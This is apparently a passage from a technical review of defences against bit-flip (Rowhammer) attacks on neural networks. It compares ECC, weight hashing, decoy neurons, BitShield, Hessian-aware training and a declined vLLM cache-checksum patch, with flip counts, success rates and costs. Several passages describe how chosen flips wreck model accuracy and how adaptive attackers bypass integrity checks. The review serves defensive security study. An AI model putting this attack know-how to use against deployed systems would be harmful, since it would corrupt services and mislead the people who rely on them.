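The odds are far worse if every flip lands on a top exponent bit, even when the attacker cannot choose the weight. Some of the GPUHammer flips were of this kind. If p is the share of erratic parameters, the chance that five flips hit at least one is:

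1 − (1 − p)⁵

In the experiments on Hessian-aware training, p was 43.35% for the normal ResNet50 and 36.59% for the Hessian-aware one. The formula gives 1 − 0.5665⁵, or 94%, for the normal model and 1 − 0.6341⁵, or 90%, for the Hessian-aware one. The published counts imply lower values of p, about 38% and 32%, which give 91% and 85%. Either way, the training does little to stop an attacker who can cause five such flips, although the damage may be milder.

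These odds do not apply to an attacker who can choose which bit to corrupt. ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, so 36.59% of them still leaves about nine million to choose from.

The machine's defences do much better against the same five flips. ResNet50's weights fill about 100 megabytes, or 6.25 million ECC blocks of 16 bytes. Five flips at random positions form ten pairs, so the chance that any two share a block is about 1 in 625,000. ECC would almost always correct all five. A hash over all the weights would also detect them, whether or not the weights were erratic.

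### When usable flips are scarce

Making an attack need more flips does help if the attacker cannot flip most of the required bits. Suppose an attack must flip every bit on a fixed list, and each bit has the same independent chance of sitting in a cell that flips in the right direction. The table shows the chance that every bit on the list sits in such a cell.

| Chance that each bit can flip | List of 1 bit | List of 13 bits | List of 31 bits |
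|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.01% | About 1 in 2 billion |
| 90% | 90% | 25% | 4% |
| 99% | 99% | 88% | 73% |

Raising the number of bits an attack must flip from 13 to 31 makes it about 260,000 times less likely to work when half the bits can flip, but barely changes its odds when 99% can. When few bits can flip, real attackers have better odds than this because they can replace an unusable bit with another, as the PrisonBreak attackers did when they had only ten flippable cells.

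The proportion of memory bits that can be flipped varies widely. *BITSHIELD*, a 2025 paper on protecting compiled models, uses an earlier survey of 40 DDR4 modules. The averages for four manufacturers ranged from 0.16 to 26.4 flippable bits per million, and the worst module had 64.5. On GPUs with ECC off, the rate has risen from about 0.002 per million with GPUHammer to as many as 44 with GPUThor. A defence that relied in 2025 on flippable bits being scarce is now much less useful on the most vulnerable cards.

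### Chosen sign flips

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, studied flips of a weight's sign bit, which turn 0.3 into −0.3. Their simplest attack uses only the stored weights, without any data or running the model. Ten chosen flips caused a relative accuracy drop of more than 60% in 43 of 48 image classifiers, while 100,000 random sign flips did no consistent harm to many of them.

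They also tested three language models on 50 mathematics questions. All the random flips in the table were in the first five blocks of layers.

| Model | Accuracy before | After random sign flips | After chosen sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 70% after 27 flips | 0% after 2 flips |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 80% after 100 flips | About 4% after 4 flips |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 92% after 100 flips | 0% after 17 flips |

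A model can therefore tolerate many random flips and still fail after a few chosen ones. The type of bit also matters, since flipping the top exponent bit in one randomly picked weight reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%.

Galil and colleagues then tried their attack on three existing defences and concluded that it fully or largely bypassed all of them, but they give flip counts only for a ResNet-18 with binary weights. Its relative accuracy drop was 13% after two flips, 61% after three, 90% after five and 97% after ten. He and colleagues had reported that their defended networks needed at least 19 times as many flips as undefended ones, but they tested different networks and used a gradient-guided search.

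Weight scaling, another of the three, stores each weight θ multiplied by a constant c and divides by c during inference. If c is 10 and an error adds 0.5 to the stored value, the weight changes by only 0.05. A sign flip turns the stored value cθ into −cθ, and dividing by c gives −θ, so weight scaling cannot stop sign flips.

The result for DeepNcode, which stores weights as longer codewords, is less clear. Galil and colleagues argue that an attacker who can see the decoded weights can flip several bits to reach another valid codeword with the opposite sign. This attack still needs several flips per weight, and DeepNcode was designed to increase that number. Galil and colleagues also describe DeepNcode as encoding floating-point weights, although Velčický and colleagues designed it for 4-bit and 8-bit weights.

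The study did not test an integrity check that runs during inference. One such check, a hash over all the weights, would detect a flipped sign like any other change.

Training that reduces the curvature of the loss might help more against sign flips than against exponent flips. A sign flip changes a weight θ by 2θ, so the second-order estimate of the rise in loss is ½ × H × (2θ)², or 2θ²H, where H is the curvature along that weight. For a weight of 0.3 and a curvature of 4, the estimated rise is 0.72, and halving the curvature would halve it. The change in the weight is still large enough to make the estimate rough, and only an experiment could show whether Hessian-aware training slows this attack.

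Protecting the most sensitive weights worked better than the three existing defences. Galil and colleagues tested a gradient-guided attack of up to ten bit flips, assuming that copies or error correction protected 1% of the weights. This protection reduced the relative accuracy drop from 89% to zero for ResNet-18 and from 94% to 1.3% for ResNet-50. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy, although they write that the protection stopped the attack on every model they tried. Ten flips is also a small number for an attack. In Rahaman and Bhunia's tests, a normally trained ResNet-18 with a code over its most sensitive 1% of weights had only 26% accuracy after 200 flips.

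### Attackers who plan around a defence

Trained resilience usually doesn't rely on a secret. An adaptive attacker can search the finished weights directly, so the defence should be judged by how much protection remains after that search. Many checks rely on a secret, such as RADAR's key or the positions of decoy neurons. They can work well against an attacker who knows the method but fail if the secret leaks.

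Chen and colleagues compared three earlier defences against adaptive attackers who flip weight bits. Aegis, a network with early exits, stopped 64% of the attacks, and Saragih and colleagues have questioned its benefits. DeepAttest, which checks a fingerprint embedded in the weights, stopped 90%, and decoy neurons stopped all the attacks.

The comparison isn't quite even, so it supports checks over resilience less clearly than it appears to. The attack lowers overall accuracy, whereas Aegis is designed to stop selective ones. The figure for decoy neurons probably counts only detection, since Liu and colleagues could not always restore accuracy against such attackers.

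### Compiled model code

All of these defences concern the weights, but a model also needs code to run. Deep-learning compilers can turn a trained network into a stand-alone program containing both the weights and the code that uses them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined 16 such programs in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. On average, each program had 16,599 code bits that did severe damage when flipped alone. In a classifier, a single such flip reduced accuracy to chance.

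The attackers also targeted nine of the programs in real DDR4 memory, five times each. An average of 1.4 bit flips reduced a classifier to chance accuracy, and no program crashed. The attackers knew each network's structure but not its weights, so keeping a fine-tuned model's weights private would not have stopped them.

Training a model to tolerate wrong weights doesn't protect against bit flips in the program's instructions, because the weights stay correct. A changed instruction can make the program skip part of a layer's calculation or write the result to the wrong place. Quantization makes attacks on weights much harder, but it didn't help against these attacks, which needed an average of 1.4 to 1.6 flips on the three quantized programs.

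Random faults are a much smaller concern for code than for weights, because code takes up so little memory. In one of the programs used to test BitShield, a thousand-class ResNet50, the code takes up 57 kilobytes and the weights about 100 megabytes, so a random bit flip is roughly 1,700 times more likely to hit a weight than code.

### BitShield's response

An integrity check in a compiled program is also code, so a single bit flip can make the program skip the comparison between a checksum and its reference signature. Chen and colleagues designed BitShield, an addition to the compiler, to protect the weights, the code and the check itself.

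BitShield examines how the network arrived at each answer. It measures the distance between the network's output and a pure guess that gives every class the same probability. It then calculates the gradient of that distance for the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values. Before deployment, the software records the minimum, average and maximum of this sum over the training data and sets two limits:

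lower limit = minimum − 0.3 × (average − minimum)

upper limit = maximum + 0.3 × (maximum − average)

If the recorded values are 2, 5 and 10, the limits are 1.1 and 11.5. An answer with a sum of 15 would raise an alarm.

BitShield ties this check's calculation to a checksum of the program's code, so that skipping a simple comparison is no longer enough to disable this check. The compiler XORs some of the numbers in the calculation with the correct checksum, and the running program XORs them again with the current checksum. For example, 0101 XOR 0011 is 0110, and a second XOR with 0011 restores 0101. If a flip in the code changes the checksum to 1011, the result is 1101 instead, and this wrong number will probably push the sum outside its limits.

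BitShield also compares the code's checksum with a reference value before every layer and deliberately crashes the program if they differ. This prevents a wrong answer but causes an outage.

Chen and colleagues tested ten compiled image classifiers in simulated memory, against attackers who knew the full design. An attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without a crash or an alarm. Attacks on unprotected programs succeeded 98.75% of the time. With BitShield, no attack on the code succeeded, but 7.5% of attacks on the weights did. When attackers avoided up to 90% of the weight bits that most affected the check, their success rate rose to about 15%.

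Of 5,000 attacks on code protected by BitShield, 2,346 failed because the attacker found no suitable bits to flip. BitShield had left fewer bits to choose from, and the simulated memory often had no flippable cell among them. If the memory had more flippable cells, BitShield would presumably have to rely more on its alarms.

BitShield added 2.5% to inference time on average and 8.2% for the thousand-class network. It requires recompiling the model but not retraining it. The extra time grows with the number of classes, so the check could take much longer for a language model that scores 128,000 tokens.

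### Code compiled during serving

Language model servers often use just-in-time (JIT) compilation, which means they compile parts of the computation while the model is running and reuse them for later requests. The GPU does most of the arithmetic, but code on the CPU chooses which compiled part to use and what work to send to the GPU. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that one flipped bit in this CPU code can ruin a model's output or make the model extremely slow.

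A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was tested with two existing defences, FaR and LM-Fix. FaR rewires some of a finished model's layers so that the model tolerates more wrong weights. LM-Fix runs a fixed test input through the model and repairs damaged weights.

| Defence | Flips in the weights | One flip in serving code: perplexity | A different single flip: response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Perplexity doubled after 2 flips | 35,831 times normal | 188 times normal |
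| FaR | Perplexity 1.97 times normal after 5 flips | 35,831 times normal | 206 times normal |
| LM-Fix | Detected and repaired all 4 flips | 37,429 times normal | 184 times normal |

Both defences worked against the errors they were built for, but neither reduced the damage from a bit flip in the serving code. The published result for LM-Fix includes the damage but not whether its test detected the fault. A test input that runs through the same faulty code should produce wrong scores, so LM-Fix might still detect the nonsense output, but repairing the weights would not fix it. No output test could detect the slowdown, because the model's answers stay the same.

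Wang and colleagues also carried out the attack in real memory on four models with 4 to 8 billion weights each. Perplexity rose by a factor of 287 to 7.2 million. In the slowdown attacks, responses took 97 to 125 times as long. One request to Qwen3-8B took 106 seconds instead of the usual 0.85 and returned the same text.

The attackers observed only 137 flips, in 49 memory pages, while looking for usable cells. That was enough because the attack needs only one flip, and any of several bits in the code will work. The attack requires no knowledge of the model. The flips were in the computer's main memory, so ECC on the GPU would not have prevented them. However, the test machine used DDR4 without ECC, and ordinary server ECC would correct a single flip. Wang and colleagues cite other research that has bypassed ECC, but they did not test their own attack on memory with ECC.

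An operator could detect the slowdown by monitoring response times, and a hash over the code could reveal either kind of damage. BitShield would need a substantial redesign to protect this serving code.

### GPU page tables

GPUBreach, one of the 2026 attacks that can take over a whole machine, corrupts the GPU's page tables rather than the weights or the model's code. Page tables record where each program's data sits in memory, so altering them lets the attacker's program write to GPU memory that belongs to other programs.

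This removes the limit that most defences built into the model depend on. Raising the number of bit flips an attack needs from 13 to 31 makes no difference to an attacker who can overwrite all 25 million weights of a ResNet50 with ordinary writes. Rotation, binary weights and clipped ranges also fail, because the attacker can store a different model.

An attacker with the same access can defeat an integrity check by replacing the reference signatures in GPU memory or changing the code that compares them. A MAC that the chip itself verifies, as in SILK, should resist this, but no one has shown SILK working on a server GPU.

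The best protection is to prevent the first bit flip in the page tables. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stopped the GPUBreach attack, but the GPUThor attack has since taken control of a host computer with ECC enabled.

### The defences compared

In the table, "measured" means an experiment tested the case, often in software and on image classifiers. "Argued" means the result follows from the design or a calculation, and "untested" means the evidence covered here does not settle it. Unchosen flips are flips that an attacker causes without controlling where they land.

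| Defence | Random faults | Unchosen flips | Chosen flips | Adaptive attacker | Errors outside the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECC (SECDED) | Corrects single flips; measured | Corrects or detects nearly all; measured | Makes attacks on weights much harder; argued | Failed to prevent a host takeover; measured | Covers all data in protected memory, with the same limits; measured |
| Hash of all weights | Detects nearly all; measured | Detects nearly all; argued | Detects; measured | Detects if the references and the check are safe; argued | Misses; argued |
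| Decoy neurons | Miss most; argued | Miss most; argued | Detect, and usually restore accuracy; measured | Detect while positions stay secret; measured | Miss; argued |
| LM-Fix | Detects about 95% of single flips; measured | Detects nearly all groups of flips; measured | Detected all attacks tried; measured | Untested | Did not prevent damage from serving-code flips; measured |
| Hessian-aware training | Slightly fewer harmful faults; measured | 90% chance of a harmful hit in five flips, down from 94%; argued | Needs more flips; measured | Untested | No effect; argued |
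| Binary weights | Limit the damage per flip; argued | Limit the damage per flip; argued | Fail after a few sign flips; measured | Fail against selective attacks; measured | No effect; argued |
| Rotation | Prevented all failures in the trials; measured | Spreads the damage; argued | Needs many more flips; measured | Held up against one gradient-guided search; measured | No effect; argued |
| Aegis | Untested | Untested | Reduces selective attacks; measured | Reduces attacks while exit choices stay random; measured | No effect; argued |
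| BitShield | Untested | Untested | Detects most; measured | Detects most; measured | Stopped all attacks on compiled code; measured. Does not cover serving code; argued |

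## Barriers to deployment

Pranto and colleagues say few operators have adopted defences in hardware or system software because these defences need new components or changes across a whole platform. This is one of their reasons for recommending changes to the model. They cite no deployment figures, and their explanation fits some defences much better than others.

### Defences already in use

ECC is the main exception. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards come with it built in and turned on, according to *Rowhammer Is Coming For Your NVIDIA HPC Cards* (Hellstrom, 2025), so their owners don't have to change anything. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) reports that GPUs with GDDR memory often have ECC off by default, and that tenants can turn it off. The cloud provider that Lin and colleagues used for three of their four vulnerable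 cards gave them no option to turn ECC on, so only the provider could enable it.

Spoczynski and Melara describe a growing number of industry tools for signing model files, including a specification from OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software. However, a signature helps only when the model is loaded.

Many operators already collect the error reports that NVIDIA tells them to monitor. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads a GPU's temperature, memory use and error events and passes them to monitoring software. According to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026), researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed this tool to the internet between March and May 2026. These servers had over 12,000 GPUs and belonged to nearly 300 organisations. Total use must be higher, since the scans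 found only publicly reachable servers. But the count doesn't show how many operators read the error events or have ECC turned on. The tool also had a flaw that let outsiders crash it, which could keep the operator from noticing an attack on the memory.

Checks designed for neural networks are at an earlier stage. The timings for RADAR and SILK come from simulations. The explanation from Pranto and colleagues fits SILK well because SILK needs a new chip, but it fits LM-Fix and ModelShield less well because both are software for existing GPUs. The number of companies that run such checks privately can't be determined from published research, since operators don't need to announce that they hash their weights.

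Adoption may also be low because the threat still looks remote. Sims writes that Rowhammer has not been reported outside research. An operator may therefore leave ECC off to avoid a slowdown of up to 10%.

### Who pays and who benefits

Per-row activation counting requires work from both the memory maker and the GPU vendor, and neither part works without the other. The operators who buy the cards and their customers get the benefit. The manufacturers recover their costs only if buyers pay more for better protection, and buyers cannot easily judge protection from a specification sheet.

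If a cloud provider turns on error-correcting code (ECC), its customers get less memory and slower inference, and a competitor that leaves ECC off can advertise the faster card. If a bit flips with ECC off, the customer's model gives wrong answers, but the customer may never trace them to the provider's memory.

The developer pays for training that makes a model resilient to memory corruption, but the benefit goes to whoever runs the model. A company that serves its own model gets that benefit, while one that publishes its weights mostly protects other people's services. Publication also gives attackers the exact weights they need to plan a targeted attack. The developers whose models are easiest to target may therefore have the least financial reason to train them for resilience.

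Someone who downloads a published model can check its signature, turn on ECC if the card has it, and run a check on the weights. With some technical skill, they can also apply a rotation. They can't add counters to the memory, and they rarely have the data or computing power to repeat the training.

### Consumer cards and replacement

NVIDIA advises turning on ECC, but many consumer cards have no such setting. Sims reports comments from researchers who say that one consumer card, the RTX 3060, is vulnerable to Rowhammer. The researchers suggest turning on the IOMMU, but that doesn't protect weights stored on the card.

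Consumer cards also appear in servers. Some of the exposed machines that Lava found had RTX 4090 or 5090 cards. OSG said in its August 2026 notice that its shared computing pool has included the RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card from 2018 with GDDR6 memory. NVIDIA has not confirmed that the 2080 Ti is vulnerable, and Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the 4090 they tested.

When someone runs a model at home, usually on a graphics card they don't share with strangers, the danger comes from programs they install or let an AI agent run. The Next Web points out that a software package or a downloaded model can bring hostile code to a card with only one user.

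The Next Web reports that the researchers think a complete fix requires new memory chips. Manufacturers would have to design and produce those chips, and operators would then have to replace cards that still work. Replacement may take many years, since OSG still considered the 2080 Ti worth mentioning eight years after its release.

Hellstrom suggests moving to Hopper or Blackwell cards. Lava's estimate of $100 million for about 12,000 exposed GPUs averages roughly $8,300 each. At that price, replacing 1,000 cards would cost $8.3 million, while turning on ECC and buying 100 more cards to make up for a 10% slowdown would cost $830,000. The average covers both consumer and server GPUs, and new data centre cards usually cost much more, so the real gap is probably wider. Many operators will keep their old cards and turn on ECC where they can.

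### The price of separate GPUs

A cloud provider can remove much of the risk by giving each customer a separate GPU, but The Next Web notes that this conflicts with the business of smaller cloud companies, which sell shared GPU time by the hour. Short-term capacity already costs twice as much as long-term capacity, and separating customers would raise the price further.

The extra cost of isolation depends on how much of the time each customer needs the GPU. Suppose four customers each keep a card busy for a quarter of the day, at unpredictable times. They can share one card with some waiting, but separate cards would require four times as much hardware for the same work. If each needs a fixed six-hour period, the provider can rent them the same card in turn. A customer who keeps a whole card busy all day pays nothing extra.

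Large providers had more time to prepare for GPUThor than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the attack on 29 April 2026 and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Smaller providers presumably had to wait for NVIDIA's public notice in August. OSG points out that the attack has no CVE, the catalogue number for a known vulnerability, so companies that rely on automated scans for CVE numbers could overlook it.

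### The patch that vLLM declined

Deployment can also depend on whether the maintainers of serving software accept a security measure. In April 2026 the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, declined a proposed integrity check. The patch needed no new hardware, so platform changes may not be the main obstacle.

The check protects the KV cache instead of the weights. A language model calculates sets of numbers called keys and values for each token of text it processes, and the server stores them in GPU memory to avoid recalculating them for every new token. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its model. Since version 0.6.0, vLLM has by default kept one copy of the cached blocks for that shared opening and used it for every such request. A bit flip in one of these blocks can affect all later requests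 with the same opening until vLLM discards the block, and a hash of the weights would not detect the error.

Yamamoto and Matsuura measured the effect by using software to flip bits in the cached values. They tested all 16 bit positions of the BF16 format in 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, and compared the answers before and after each flip. On average, flipping the lowest mantissa bit changed 20% of the answers that used the damaged blocks. Flipping the top exponent bit changed 92% and usually produced nonsense. At 13 of the 16 positions, the altered answers almost always remained coherent. In one example, the suggested labels for a picture of an atom changed from "Hydrogen" or "Helium" to "Hydrogen" or "Oxygen".

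Outputs for requests with a different opening did not change in any of the 120 trials that tested them. In a further experiment on two models, the damage did not fade over the next 100 requests. Yamamoto and Matsuura argue that cache errors are harder to notice than weight errors because weight errors affect every request. But the TFL attack on weights was also selective, so the difference is smaller than they suggest.

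These results measure changes in wording, and many of the altered answers may have been just as good as the originals. The researchers turned off random sampling so that only the bit flip could change an answer, but in ordinary use a chat model's wording often varies between requests. They also did not test whether a flip in cached safety instructions could weaken a model's refusals, which would be a more serious result.

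The proposed patch computes a SHA-256 hash of each shared block when the block is full and checks the hash whenever a new request uses the block. If the hash doesn't match, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it. The patch adds about 100 lines of code and is optional. In a test, it detected all 120 bit flips and raised no false alarms. A bit can still flip between the check and the GPU's use of the block, but the next check would find it, so the damage would be limited to one batch of requests.

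Yamamoto and Matsuura sent the patch to the maintainers on 8 April 2026. By their account, the maintainers declined it because they did not consider the threat scenario plausible in current deployments.

Good arguments support the maintainers' view. The experiments assume an attacker who can flip any chosen bit, and Yamamoto and Matsuura acknowledge that nobody has used Rowhammer to reach a particular shared block. A Rowhammer attacker must also run a program on the same GPU, while customers of a typical chat service only send text. Someone who could flip chosen bits in the GPU's memory might prefer to attack the weights or the page tables, which the patch doesn't protect.

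The overhead may also be much higher than in the tests, where the model generated 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference within measurement error. The researchers sent one request at a time, on a machine whose CPU and GPU share memory. On a separate GPU, the software would have to copy about 2.25 mebibytes to the CPU for every block of 16 tokens. A shared opening of 10,000 tokens fills 625 blocks, or about 1.5 gigabytes. Copying them at 32 gigabytes per second would take about 46 milliseconds. If a CPU needs three minutes to hash 100 gigabytes, in line with the estimate by Spoczynski and Melara, hashing them would take more than 2.5 seconds per request. The patch as tested could therefore be impractical for long shared openings, though a simpler hash or one computed on the GPU could be much faster.

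However, the maintainers decided before GPUThor was published, and GPUThor produced far more bit flips than earlier GPU attacks. Some providers also let customers run their own programs on time-shared cards, where the attack scenario is more plausible. The patch would also detect random memory faults, and operators could avoid its overhead by leaving it off.

The refusal still seems reasonable for a company that runs vLLM on GPUs it controls, but it is harder to defend for a time-shared GPU without ECC. The reported reason was doubt that the attack was plausible. Even a defence that is easy to install may not be adopted if the people responsible for the software doubt the threat.

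### Training at the scale of a language model

Training defences avoid changes to the machine, but they require access to the training process. Many developers publish a model's weights without the data or the full training code. An outside company can fine-tune the model on its own data, but a model that tolerates memory errors on that data may not tolerate them on other tasks.

Hessian-aware training could also be expensive. On ResNet50, an image classifier, it took 1.18 times as long as normal training with the penalty on only the last layer. If cost rises in proportion to training time, a run that normally costs $10 million would cost $1.8 million more, though nobody has shown that this ratio holds at such a scale. With the penalty on the last four layers, training took 2.3 times as long, which would add about $13 million. With the penalty on all of ResNet-18, it took 9.4 times as long,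 which would add $84 million.

These figures assume that the developer applies the method throughout a run it would have paid for anyway. If the model is already finished, the developer must pay for the whole fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning on a tenth as much data would normally cost about $1 million, or $1.18 million with the penalty. Nobody knows whether a tenth would be enough for a large language model. Pranto and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-tiny, the small transformer in their tests, for 90 epochs, which is closer to a second training run than to a quick adjustment.

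Choosing the settings adds to the cost. Pranto and colleagues tried five values for the strength of the penalty, along with different batch sizes and numbers of random vectors. A developer can repeat a small experiment many times, but not a $10 million run. The developer could instead choose the settings on small models, but they might not work on a large one. LEAN's penalty, for example, was probably too strong for the largest language model tested.

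The method can also make training unstable. On the digit classifiers, basic gradient descent did not work well with the added penalty, so the researchers changed the optimizer and applied the penalty only when the estimated trace was higher than in earlier steps. A developer would have to find out whether these measures are enough for a language model before relying on them in an expensive training run.

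A loss of accuracy may discourage developers more than the cost of computing. Hessian-aware training lowered ResNet50's accuracy by about one percentage point. Customers who compare models on public tests can see a lower score but not a greater tolerance for bit flips.

Testing is also much harder on large models. Testing every bit of ResNet-18 would take an estimated 503 days. An 8-billion-weight model in a 16-bit format has about 360 times as many bits, so testing it at the same rate would take around 500 years. Developers can test a sample of bits to estimate the average damage, but the sample may miss the few bits that an attacker would choose. Published tests of Hessian-aware training go no larger than ResNet50, while those of rotation include large language models.

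### New releases, fine-tuning and quantization

A developer has to repeat the training for each new model, and later changes may undo the benefit. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the loss on new examples without penalizing curvature, so it can move the weights to a steeper part of the loss surface. It can also create large weights in a model whose developer had limited the range of the weights. Pranto and colleagues did not test whether their improvement survives fine-tuning.

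Quantization to 8 bits is less of a concern because the tests of targeted attacks on Hessian-aware networks already used quantized weights. For 4-bit weights, Pranto and colleagues measured how much accuracy the networks kept after quantization, but not how well they withstood bit flips.

Integrity checks also need new reference signatures whenever the weights change. Spoczynski and Melara write that a typical service may have to verify dozens of model versions a day, which can take hours of CPU time. They also mention adapters, small sets of added weights that adjust a model for a particular task. A check that covers only the main model would miss a bit flip in an adapter. But computing new signatures for a 100-gigabyte model takes minutes, while repeating resilient training can take days or longer. A company that often fine-tunes its models would therefore find it easier to add a hash or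 a rotation after fine-tuning than to repeat resilient training.

### What each defence costs

The table combines measurements and estimates from different machines and models, so small differences between rows mean little. Running costs are those that continue while the model is in service.

| Defence | Who must change what | Running cost | One-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC on a card that supports it | Operator or cloud provider turns it on | Up to 10% slower inference and 6.25% of memory on an A6000 | Changing a setting |
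| Per-row activation counting | Memory maker adds counters; GPU vendor changes the controller; operator buys new cards | Unknown for GPUs | New hardware |
| Separate GPU for each customer | Cloud provider changes how it rents out cards | Depends on how long the cards stand idle | Possibly more cards |
| Signed model files | Developer signs each version; operator verifies it | None during inference | Minutes per 100 GB on a CPU, for each version |
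| Hash of all weights | Operator or serving-software maintainer adds the check | At least 0.07% of GPU time for a 70 GB model checked every 30 seconds | Software work, and new signatures for each version |
| LM-Fix | Operator adds the test and stores reference data | About 1% to 8% more time in five models, with a 200-token test after each answer | Preparing reference data for each version |
| SILK | Chip designer adds a circuit; developer or operator prepares the weights | 0.4% to 1.1% more time in simulation | New chip, with added circuitry equal to 25% of the accelerator's area |
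| Decoy neurons | Developer or operator alters the model; operator runs the checks | 1.1% to 9.7% more time on classifiers | Brief retraining or rescaling, and up to 1.9 points of accuracy |
| Checksums for shared cache blocks | vLLM maintainers accept the patch, or an operator maintains a modified version | No measurable slowdown with one request at a time; probably higher on separate GPUs | About 100 lines of code |
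| Hessian-aware training | Developer trains or fine-tunes the model | None | 1.18 times normal training for ResNet50's last layer; 9.4 times for all of ResNet-18 |
| Binary weights | Developer trains the model from scratch | None; the weights need less memory | A full training run and about 4% of accuracy |
| Rotation | Operator converts the weights and changes the serving software | 0.5% to 9.8% more time per generated token in four models | Running the model on about 262,000 tokens |

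## Combining trained resilience with integrity checks

An operator can run integrity checks on a model that also tolerates bit flips. Pranto and colleagues argue that the two work well together because a less sensitive model has fewer weights that need protection. Such a model should also lose less accuracy when a check misses a flip.

### How each could help the other

An integrity check is more likely to detect an attack that needs more flips. Suppose a check covers a secret, random 10% of the weights, so each flip has a 90% chance of escaping detection. Ruining an 8-bit ResNet-18 took 13 flips after normal training and 31 after Hessian-aware training. The 13-flip attack would escape with probability 0.9¹³, or 25%, and the 31-flip attack with probability 0.9³¹, or about 4%.

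Resilience also gives a periodic check more time to catch an attack. At DeepHammer's pace, Hessian-aware training lengthens the same attack from about one minute to two and a half. If the operator checks every two minutes and reloads the model after a failed check, the attack can reduce a normal network to chance accuracy before the check runs, while the Hessian-aware network would be damaged but should still be above chance.

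Trained resilience helps less when the integrity check is a hash of all the weights. The hash detects the first flip whether or not the flip matters, and computing it requires reading every weight, even if only a few are sensitive. Resilience therefore doesn't reduce the work of checking, but it limits the damage between a flip and the next check.

### Decoy neurons in Hessian-aware networks

Pranto and colleagues tested their training method in combination with NeuroPots, which places decoy neurons where an attacker is likely to target the model and checks only those neurons. They counted the bit flips needed to lower accuracy by more than 10%, averaged over five runs.

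| Network | Normal training | Hessian-aware, same number of decoys | Hessian-aware, fewer decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 11 ± 2 flips with 25 decoys | 21 ± 4 flips with 25 decoys | 12 ± 2 flips with 10 decoys |
| ResNet18 | 15 ± 3 flips with 50 decoys | 34 ± 3 flips with 50 decoys | 15 ± 4 flips with 20 decoys |
| ResNet50 | 17 ± 3 flips with 150 decoys | 31 ± 5 flips with 150 decoys | 16 ± 4 flips with 30 decoys |

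An operator can therefore keep all the decoys and make the attack take about twice as long, or remove 60% to 80% of them and keep about the same resistance. Accuracy before the attack barely changed. ResNet50 scored 76.09% after normal training and 76.01% after Hessian-aware training, although the main experiments in the same paper give 75.09% for the latter. The two Hessian-aware figures may come from separate training runs.

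The experiment doesn't show how much the decoys contribute to the combined result, because it includes no Hessian-aware network without decoys. With Hessian-aware training alone, reducing ResNet50 to chance accuracy took 29 flips instead of 11. That count uses a different stopping point, so it can't be compared directly with the combined result. Still, the network with 30 decoys might have resisted nearly as well with none.

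Reducing ResNet50's decoys from 150 to 30 cut the reported inference time from 0.84 to 0.37 seconds and storage from 99 to 34 kilobytes. The storage saving is tiny next to about 100 megabytes of weights. The time saving is hard to reconcile with the original NeuroPots tests, where checks and repairs added at most 9.7% to inference time. If removing 120 decoys saved 0.47 seconds, then at that rate 150 decoys would account for about 0.59 of the 0.84 seconds. Pranto and colleagues may have used a slower implementation, or the reported times may cover only the checks. If the times cover only the checks, an operator with the original overhead of 9.7% would save about 5% of inference time.

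### RADAR in Hessian-aware networks

The second experiment used RADAR, which checks groups of weights using two-bit signatures and sets a damaged group to zero. The table gives accuracy after what the paper describes as 15 random bit flips. Each group contained 8 weights in ResNet20 and 512 in ResNet18.

| Network | Accuracy before the flips | Normal training, after flips | Normal training, after repair | Hessian-aware, after flips | Hessian-aware, after repair |
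|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, ten classes | 90.13% | 18.01% | 81.13% | 27.93% | 88.23% |
| ResNet18, a thousand classes | 69.34% | 0.19% | 60.18% | 15.29% | 64.88% |

Hessian-aware training improved accuracy after repair by 7.1 percentage points on ResNet20 and 4.7 on ResNet18. This is probably more because it helped the networks tolerate the repair than because it helped them tolerate the flips. Setting a weight to zero changes it only by its own value, which is small for most weights, and a flat loss surface protects best against small changes. A separate pruning test, which set the least important weights to zero, supports this explanation. The Hessian-aware ResNet18 kept its accuracy with up to 70% of its weights removed, while the normal network's accuracy fell to about zero at that level.

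The flips were probably chosen to do damage rather than picked at random. Rakin and colleagues found that a hundred random flips lowered an 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy by less than one percentage point, so 15 should not reduce it to 0.19%. The 18.01% for ResNet20 is also exactly the accuracy that Li and colleagues reported in the RADAR paper after ten chosen flips. Chosen flips would make the result more relevant to attacks, but only if the search ran separately on the Hessian-aware network, because flips chosen for the normal network would do less harm to a different one.

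An operator can also use the extra resilience to enlarge the groups, which reduces the number of signatures.

| Network | Training | Weights per group | Accuracy after repair | Check time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | Normal | 8 | 81.13% | 0.06 ms | 8.2 KB |
| ResNet20 | Hessian-aware | 64 | 80.93% | 0.02 ms | 3.2 KB |
| ResNet18 | Normal | 512 | 60.18% | 3.32 ms | 5.6 KB |
| ResNet18 | Hessian-aware | 1,024 | 59.47% | 1.86 ms | 2.95 KB |

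With the larger groups, repaired accuracy is about the same as in the normal networks, so the operator has to choose between better recovery and a check with lower overhead.

Some of the ResNet20 figures are inconsistent. Pranto and colleagues call the increase in group size from 8 to 64 fourfold, but it is eightfold. They report a 69% saving in both time and storage, but their measurements give 67% for time and 61% for storage. Groups eight times as large should need an eighth of the signature storage, or about 1 kilobyte, but the reported figure is 3.2 kilobytes. The ResNet18 figures are more consistent, since doubling the group size roughly halves the storage.

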